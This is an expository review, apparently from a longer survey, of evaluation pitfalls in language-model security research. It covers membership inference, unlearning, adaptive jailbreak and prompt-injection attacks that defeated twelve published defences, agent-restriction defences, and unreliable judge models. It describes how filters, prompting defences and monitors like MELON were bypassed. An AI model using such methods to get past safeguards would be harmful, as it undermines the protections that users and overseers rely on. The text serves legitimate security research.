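| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends its findings to models it did not test | 34 |
| Context truncation | The model cannot take in the whole input | 24 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The result may depend on one fixed or poorly chosen prompt | 23 |

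The papers themselves discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found, and none discussed model ambiguity.

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, but a pitfall doesn't necessarily make a paper's results wrong. In 62 of them, missing version details alone would be enough to count the paper as affected. Such omissions make a result hard to reproduce, but they don't make it false. For 27 of the 47 papers with data leakage, the reviewers thought leakage was likely but had no direct evidence. Only about half of the 72 papers study the security of language models, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding bugs in software. The study therefore doesn't show how many published conclusions about attacks and defences are wrong, though its own experiments show that some of these pitfalls can change results considerably.

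### Membership inference without a proper control

Researchers can find out how a piece of training data affects a model by comparing the model with a control trained without that data. This is practical for small classifiers. For a large language model, a single training run can cost millions of dollars, so clean controls are rare in research on poisoning. Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers may not know what to leave out of a control's training data.

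Tests of membership inference attacks, for example, can go badly wrong as a result. These attacks are attempts to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They can reveal private information, and might also show that a model was trained on copyrighted books or on the questions in a benchmark later used to test it.

In a sound test, researchers randomly split one collection of texts in two and train a model on one part. The attacker must then tell the texts in that part (members) from the rest (non-members). The two groups differ only by chance, so an attacker who never looks at the model can do no better than guess. Researchers often score attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

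If a company does not disclose its training data, researchers cannot make a random split. Many have instead used older texts that were probably in the training data as members and texts from after the model's release as non-members. An attack can then score well by recognising old texts.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared published attacks with classifiers that never query the model. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members, a rule that only looked for dates in the text found 52.3%, and a simple classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

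Careful filtering did not solve the problem. In another dataset, both groups contained only books published between 1850 and 1910. The members were added to the online library Project Gutenberg before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. In the meantime, the library had changed the web links at the start of each book from ".htm" to ".html". By exploiting small differences like this, a classifier that did not use the model found 55.1% of the members with 1% false alarms, while the best attack that used the model found 18.8%.

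The blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined. Some margins were tiny, such as an AUC of 0.799 against 0.796, but even a tie would mean that the attack's score is no evidence that the model leaks anything, because the blind classifiers do not use the model. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the same field, likewise found strong differences between members and non-members in six datasets that researchers had built after a model's release.

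*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had a proper control because it used the Pythia models, whose public training data comes with a separate test set. On Wikipedia texts from both sets, the best of five attacks on the largest model had an AUC of 0.579. When the researchers replaced the non-members with newer Wikipedia articles, the AUC rose to 0.796. The model and the attack were the same, so most of the apparent success in the second test came from the choice of non-members.

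The low score could still mean that the attack was weak. Stronger attacks use reference models, which the attacker trains on different random halves of a dataset. About half of the reference models are trained on any given text, so the attacker can check whether the target model resembles those models or the rest. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 such models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The attack clearly beat guessing, but under typical training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7. It did better when a model was trained on the same data twice. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

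Rando and colleagues say that building such controls for generative models is computationally impractical. Hayes and colleagues show that it can be done for models of up to a billion parameters, but only by training thousands of them. Leading commercial models are far larger, and their training data is secret.

Results also depend on whether the attacker is trying to detect a single text or a whole collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models if the attacker tests many documents together, because weak signals from single paragraphs can add up. A poor result on individual texts therefore does not rule out detecting that a whole collection was used in training.

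Even with a random split, it may be unclear what counts as a member. A model can know the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews without having been trained on the book. Duan and colleagues found that after they replaced a single token in a training text, the attacks nearly always classified the altered text as a non-member. That is literally correct, but the text still contains almost everything a privacy auditor would worry about.

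### Unlearning can leave knowledge behind

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of training data from a finished model. In its original form, the goal was precise. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from the data $D$, and let $U$ be the unlearning method. To remove the data point $x$, the method has to achieve

$$U(A(D), x) \approx A(D \setminus \{x\}),$$

where ≈ means that nobody can tell the two models apart. The model on the right is the control, trained on everything except $x$.

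Developers of language models usually want to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge of biological weapons. This knowledge may be spread over many documents, and much of it overlaps with ordinary biology that the model should keep. So it is unclear which data to leave out when training a control model, and the training would be expensive anyway.

Without a control, testers often have to rely on the model's answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions on a subject correctly before unlearning and 5 afterwards. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may only have stopped stating it. A model that was never trained on the subject might also get 5 right by guessing, so even a matching score would not show that the knowledge is gone. Rando and colleagues cite several studies in which models no longer stated information that their parameters still held. An attacker who has the parameters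 may be able to recover such information by fine-tuning.

### Is the field making progress?

Some researchers object that the problems look harder only because the field has stopped studying toy versions of them. Researchers could have limited prompts as the pixel rule limits changes to images, for example with a fixed prompt length, but they chose to study unrestricted attackers. Rando and colleagues largely accept this, and agree that showing a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. But they think research that aims at scientific understanding needs problems on which researchers can measure progress.

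Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification. An image classifier has to apply the label "guacamole" to pictures of guacamole but not to pictures of cats. A language model should never give instructions for building explosives, so it does not have to determine when they are appropriate. Rando and colleagues reply that forbidden knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a request for it into questions that each look harmless. Some developers use detectors that look for patterns inside the model that signal an unwanted answer. Similar detectors for adversarial images seemed promising until researchers designed attacks against them.

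Companies increasingly combine several safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, hoping to make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but argue that complex and secret systems are hard to test rigorously. Schwinn and colleagues are more hopeful about filters, because a filter can examine the meaning of a harmful answer, whereas an altered image may look identical to the original. Secrecy limits the evidence on how well these systems work, and companies could partly fix this by giving outside testers full access.

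Many people also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful text under attack. This shows that those models are not secure, but there may still have been progress, because an attack that once took minutes may now take an expert weeks. Their argument also makes the title of the 2026 version hard to defend, since evaluations that are too unreliable to confirm progress are also too unreliable to rule it out.

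### The case for small, formal problems

For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend small problems with formal definitions. One that Schwinn and colleagues suggest is testing whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is training a model to reveal a key only after it receives a particular hidden input, then seeing whether an attack can get the key. In this second test, nobody has to judge whether the output is harmful, and the testers know that a successful input exists, so if the attack fails, the search missed it.

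The difficulty of finding the hidden input would need careful control. If the input were ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about $10^{47}$ possibilities. If the model's outputs also didn't show how close a guess was, any search would fail, including one that is good at finding real jailbreaks.

Schwinn and colleagues also discuss objections to their own proposal. Researchers who study only narrow problems may overlook some weaknesses. For example, people discovered that most leading models would answer harmful requests rephrased in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Models also change so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

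Research on images supports both sides of the argument over studying narrow problems. Because the problem limited how much an attack could change the pixels, researchers could show that dozens of defences did not work, and later compare models on a public leaderboard. After more than a decade, however, even this narrow problem remains unsolved. Narrow problems therefore seem a good way to learn which attacks search well, but solving one would be weak evidence about a commercial product with its own filters.

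Schwinn and colleagues want academics to focus on open models, including small ones, because others can repeat experiments on them. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, and assuming that they do is a mistake Evertz and colleagues found in 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed. For commercial models, Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. This would make experiments repeatable, but it would not settle what counts as harm.

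## Testing language-model defences against attackers who adapt

Adaptive testing had become normal for image classifiers by 2020, but researchers who moved to language models mostly dropped it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language-model defences had come to be tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. They re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past all of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

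### Why known attacks are an easy test

Developers often test a defence on a static test set, a fixed collection of known attacks. For example, an early version of the jailbreak benchmark from the industry group MLCommons applied known jailbreak techniques to a standard set of prompts, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). For agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, many researchers use the AgentDojo benchmark, which comes with prewritten injections. It simulates settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service, and hides an injection in the data the agent reads. A program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

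Developers can tune their defences on the same attacks. Suppose a team collects 1,000 published injections, trains a filter on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The filter misses two, so the team reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%. But most of the 200 use tricks that also appear among the 800, so the filter may only have learned their typical wording. A real attacker can write an injection that looks like an ordinary note from a colleague, and the 1% doesn't show whether the filter would catch it. *AutoPI* (2026) describes testing on a fixed set as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution".

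A low attack success rate on a static set may also reflect the model's own resistance rather than the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried AgentDojo's standard injection on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Any defence added to that model would seem to stop nearly all such injections. Newer models show similar resistance to known attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts using known ways of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

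Some developers also run an automated attack from an earlier paper, usually with a small computing budget and without adapting it to their defence. The result can then depend on which attack they choose. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared a gradient attack with a search attack, both originally built for jailbreaks, on 80 AgentDojo tasks. Against the same small model, the gradient attack had an ASR of 24.1% and the search attack had an ASR of 45.2%. They attribute the gap to the gradient attack's instability at reasonable computing budgets.

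### Twelve defences re-tested

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences of four kinds. Three change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models meant to detect attacks. The remaining two use a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as the result of an injection.

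The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming, in which people try to break the system by hand. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

The contrast is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections. Its developers reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. The table shows results for seven other defences, each applied to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. "Static" is the benchmark's standard injection, and "adaptive" is the search attack with up to 800 queries per task.

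| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
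| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Second run without the request | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack cannot distinguish any of these defences from no defence at all.

The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning reached a 98% success rate against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that other researchers had already reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

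Among the filters, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard installed, compared with 74% without it. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so there is little doubt that these defences can fail. The percentages are less informative because the researchers chose a different attack for each defence and mostly kept each defence's original benchmark. They warn against using the figures to rank defences. Each figure also comes from a single search per task, and results varied a lot between runs.

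The attackers also had a lot of computing power and sometimes more information than a real attacker would have. For example, the search used against the filters had access to the detector's confidence score.

The paper slightly overstates the weakness of prompting defences when it says they offer no more robustness than an undefended model. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the rate to a high level on this model too, but they did not test this.

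### People against automated attacks

More than 500 people took part in the red-teaming competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. The researchers could compare participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

The comparison favours the human testers, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore good evidence that the search missed working attacks, but weak evidence that a typical human tester beats an automated search.

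Success rates per attempt are even harder to interpret. In one challenge, participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without the PromptGuard filter, and did not know whether a defence was present. They succeeded in 23.8% of attempts with the filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text should not make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

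*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, its reply showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

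Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, using about as much computing power as it spends on some of its largest post-training runs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the model on scenarios from the second competition, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the human participants when it had to write attacks without testing them first. GPT-Red could query the target and succeeded in far more scenarios than people had. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in general, because people may think of kinds of attack that it never tries.

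Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming may be close to its limit. But replaying old attacks on new models is another static test, and people who could work on the new models directly might still succeed.

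### Later tests of the same defences

Other researchers have confirmed that static tests overstated how well the defences worked, though their adaptive attacks usually succeeded less often than those of Nasr and colleagues. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

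Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to make adaptive testing practical for routine use. They object that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* often involved a person, which makes them hard to repeat. Their own attacker is much weaker. It refines each injection over only six rounds, with the injection's success rate as its only feedback and no information about which defence is present. The same injection must also work for several user requests. Even so, the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini rose from 0% to 28.0%. Against another filter, DataFilter, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

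Adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time in one paper and 28% in another, and Ma and colleagues measured only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attackers had different budgets and information and attacked different models, so these figures don't contradict each other, and none of them measures PIGuard's robustness in general.

Some developers of the re-tested defences have taken up adaptive testing themselves. Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, who helped create PIGuard, co-wrote AutoDojo, which presents PIGuard as its clearest example of a misleading result from static testing. Arman Zharmagambetov, one of MetaSecAlign's developers, co-wrote the report on the second competition, where a version of that model was one of the targets.

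In fairness, the original papers reported accurately on the attacks they used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) takes this view of the papers whose jailbreak defences it re-tests, and describes its own results as coming from a harder test, not as a correction. Every figure in the study comes from an attacker who knows the defence. The study could not attack one defence this way within its budget, so it lists that defence as untested rather than robust.

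### Does a defence that costs a day to break have value?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how much computation that would take. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with a good cipher. But they don't consider a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

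However, many attackers would not spend a day of GPU time. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. How much a higher cost deters serious attackers depends largely on whether they can reuse the attacks they find. Suppose a day of GPU time costs $2,000. Nobody would pay that to get into one ordinary mailbox, but if the same injection works on 20,000 users of an email assistant, the cost is ten cents per victim.

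Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on one set of tasks also worked on new tasks with the same model. However, injections developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker may have to send many queries to the real product, where the company could notice them. A defence that forces attackers to do this may be more useful than one that only uses up their GPU time.

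This dispute hardly matters for most of the defences in the table, because an attacker would not need a day on a GPU cluster to run the search attack against them. When the attack succeeded, the median number of queries it needed was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and model. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

Testers can avoid choosing one budget by reporting ASR as a curve. Let $q_i$ be the number of queries the attacker needs before the first success in scenario $i$, and count it as infinite if the attacker never succeeds. For $N$ scenarios, the ASR at a budget of $b$ queries is

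$$\text{ASR}(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_i \le b].$$

The curve cannot fall as $b$ grows. If it is still rising at the end of the test, the final value understates what a more persistent attacker could do.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give two points on such a curve for each of seven models. In 100 scenarios, a group of 16 cooperating AI agents tried to make the model perform an action unrelated to the user's request. The researchers report the share of scenarios in which the model resisted, which is converted to ASR in the table.

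| Model under attack | ASR within 150 queries | ASR within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks fairly safe at 150 queries, but the success rate of attacks against it more than doubles by 320 and would probably keep rising with a larger query budget.

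Attack success depends on more than the number of queries. The attacking agents in the table ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. Agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash did not break Argon in any scenario within 150 queries, but they broke it in 8% of scenarios when they could read its reasoning. A curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also say which model carried out the attack and what it could see.

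### What developers report about their own models

The Google DeepMind figures are unflattering, even though the company was testing its own product. They may not carry over to real use, because the researchers switched off the safeguards outside the model and gave the attacker mostly harmless goals. They chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass just by recognising danger, but a model might refuse harmful actions more often. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, with the outside safeguards on and a different attacking model, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash on only 6 of 80 tasks within 25 queries, compared with 99% of scenarios in the main test.

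OpenAI reports much lower figures for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against it in scenarios from the second competition, which OpenAI had kept out of training. This test also left out safeguards outside the model. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, so the test used the same attacker the model had learned to resist. The result is evidence that the training carries over to new scenarios, but weaker evidence of how the model would perform against attackers who work differently.

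GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, but this is another static result. Its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the hardest attacks and task types that OpenAI had held back. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

A model can also look robust by refusing more often. In *A Red-Team Study*, Anthropic's Fable 5 seemed to resist automated search better than Opus 4.8, but much of the difference came from prompts that Fable 5 refused outright.

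### Defences that restrict what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks for the names of the people attending an event. The agent plans to open the calendar entry and list the names. If the entry contains an instruction to send an email, the agent cannot follow it, because the plan has no such step. Attacks on these defences would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, however well the attacker worded the injection.

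These defences are harder to apply when the user's request leaves the actions open, as in "do everything on my to-do list", because the agent has to read the list before it knows what to do. Ma and colleagues found that filters did badly on such requests. On GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks against three filters succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time, and the success rate against PIGuard was about three times as high as it was on requests that specified everything.

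Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defences that restrict the agent's actions, stayed at or below 11% on every type of request. For open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT often allowed the agent only to read data, so an injection could not make it change anything. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

The restrictions also prevent useful work. DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points.

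The low success rates deserve some caution, because AutoDojo's attacker has a small budget and doesn't know which defence it faces. Four of AutoDojo's authors also developed ROPE, and two of them worked on DRIFT. Five of CaMeL's developers co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which did not test CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues suggest a proper test would use tasks in which the agent's actions depend on the data it reads.

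Still, the case for these defences rests on their design as well as on failed attacks. If the rules are correct and the software enforces them, an attacker cannot get a forbidden action through by rewording an injection. The guarantee weakens where a language model helps to decide what the rules allow. DRIFT uses one to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate (ASR) against it on GPT-4o mini from 2.6% to 6.4%. Progent uses one to update its rules while the agent works. Its developers attacked this part themselves and reported an ASR of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). AutoDojo's general-purpose attack later reached 7.7% in a different set-up.

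## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A program can check whether an AgentDojo agent sent the email that the attacker wanted. A program can also score some poisoning experiments. If the attacker wants gibberish, for example, it can measure the text's perplexity (how improbable the text is). But for most jailbreaks, a person or a judge model has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and their mistakes can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is.

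### From refusal phrases to judge models

Early jailbreak papers searched each answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counted the attack as successful if they found none. This method counts gibberish as a success. It also misses a successful attack if the model apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway.

Researchers later turned to classifiers trained on labelled answers, and to general language models with written scoring instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the choice of scoring method matters. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

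They tried 17 kinds of jailbreak on four models, one of which had no safety training. Five people rated how far the jailbreak had succeeded in each of 1,361 answers, and the researchers converted each answer's median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared these ratings with automated scores. The rank correlation in the table shows how closely each automated scorer agreed with people on the order of the jailbreaks' effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

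| Scorer | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Most of the older scorers overstated attack success, phrase matching most of all. The moderation service instead missed most of the harm in answers that people had rated at least partly harmful, where its scores were off by 0.761 on average.

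StrongREJECT, the researchers' own scorer, asks whether the answer would help the attacker. It uses the formula

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no specific or convincing content. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which make models more willing also tend to make their answers worse, which helps to explain why the older scorers were so far off.

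Some evaluations still use phrase matching. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over 50 requests per model.

| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
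| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two scorers and last under the third. For one model, the researchers read the 50 translation answers that a scoring model had selected, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching was clearly wrong about those. The disagreement over the science-fiction story is harder to settle because nobody labelled the answers independently. The scorers also chose among multiple answers in different ways, which may explain part of the gaps.

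Researchers usually check judges against human labels, but the labellers also need a definition of success. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how useful an answer was to an attacker. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers instead rated whether the model had complied, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy means little until researchers have defined what the judge is supposed to detect.

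### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. If $p$ is the true success rate, the expected result is

$$\text{observed ASR} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge would correctly count 45 of the 50 successes, but would also count 95 of the 950 failures as successes. A paper using this judge would report an ASR of 14% when the true figure is 5%. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded against a weaker defence, the judge would count 810 of them and 10 of the 100 failures, so the paper would report 82% when the true figure is 90%.

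The same judge therefore makes the strong defence look weaker than it is and the weak defence look stronger. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true ASR of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, where they cancel out at 75%.

Good defences are especially hard to compare. With the 90% judge, a true ASR of 1% is measured as 10.8% and a true ASR of 0.5% as 10.4%. One defence lets through twice as many attacks as the other, but their measured rates are almost the same because most of the counted successes are false alarms.

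If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can turn the formula around:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed ASR} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For the strong defence, this gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 5%. In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from human-labelled answers, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes the corrected rate uncertain too. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, however many answers the judge scores.

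The correction becomes unreliable when a judge does little better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 105%, the correction's denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed attack success rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

### The same judge on different models and attacks

A judge with the same error rates on every system could still rank defences correctly on average, but one whose error rates vary may not. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%, so the observed ASR is 46%. On the second, it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so the observed ASR is 60%. The second system therefore looks much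 less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable.

Judges make more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Defences can also cause such errors. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a judge raised more false alarms on models trained with Circuit Breakers than on ordinary ones, so without a manual check the defence would have looked weaker than it was.

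Beyer and colleagues also compared the HarmBench classifier with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge on about 5.3 million answers. The two judges' success rates differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Without human labels, this comparison can't show which judge was wrong, but a paper's conclusion could depend on which one its researchers chose.

Researchers therefore can't safely measure a judge's errors on one model and use them to correct the results for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this shortcut on ordinary exam questions. In biology, the judges were much worse at marking one model's answers than the other's, and the shortcut gave a high-confidence result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately on each model before comparing the models, which removes much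 of the saving in human labour.

### Judges against 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests judges on the answers that attacks produce. The researchers picked 100 harmful requests at random from the HarmBench benchmark and used them in five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and succeeds if any answer is harmful.

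Most of the answers were refusals, and labelling them all would have wasted the budget. The researchers therefore had people label only the answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside workers to label another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether an answer was harmful.

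Human labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit 22%.) The labellers were not especially strict, since their harmful ratings included answers that complied only partly or gave instructions that wouldn't work.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher. The paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

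Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic. When the researchers sent undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On average, answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

To compare attacks, the researchers also measured how often JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 64% for GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to the prompt, and 48% for a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search. This measure does not depend on the score threshold for calling an answer harmful, so changing the threshold would not have helped much.

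Accuracy also differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When three of the judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth usually was too, so a majority vote would not correct these errors.

The result is narrower than the title suggests. The test used only answers that had already passed one judge's screen, so it left out the refusals that any judge would recognise. The judges would score far better on all the answers an attack produces. However, only the answers that a judge flags count towards the ASR, so errors on those matter most.

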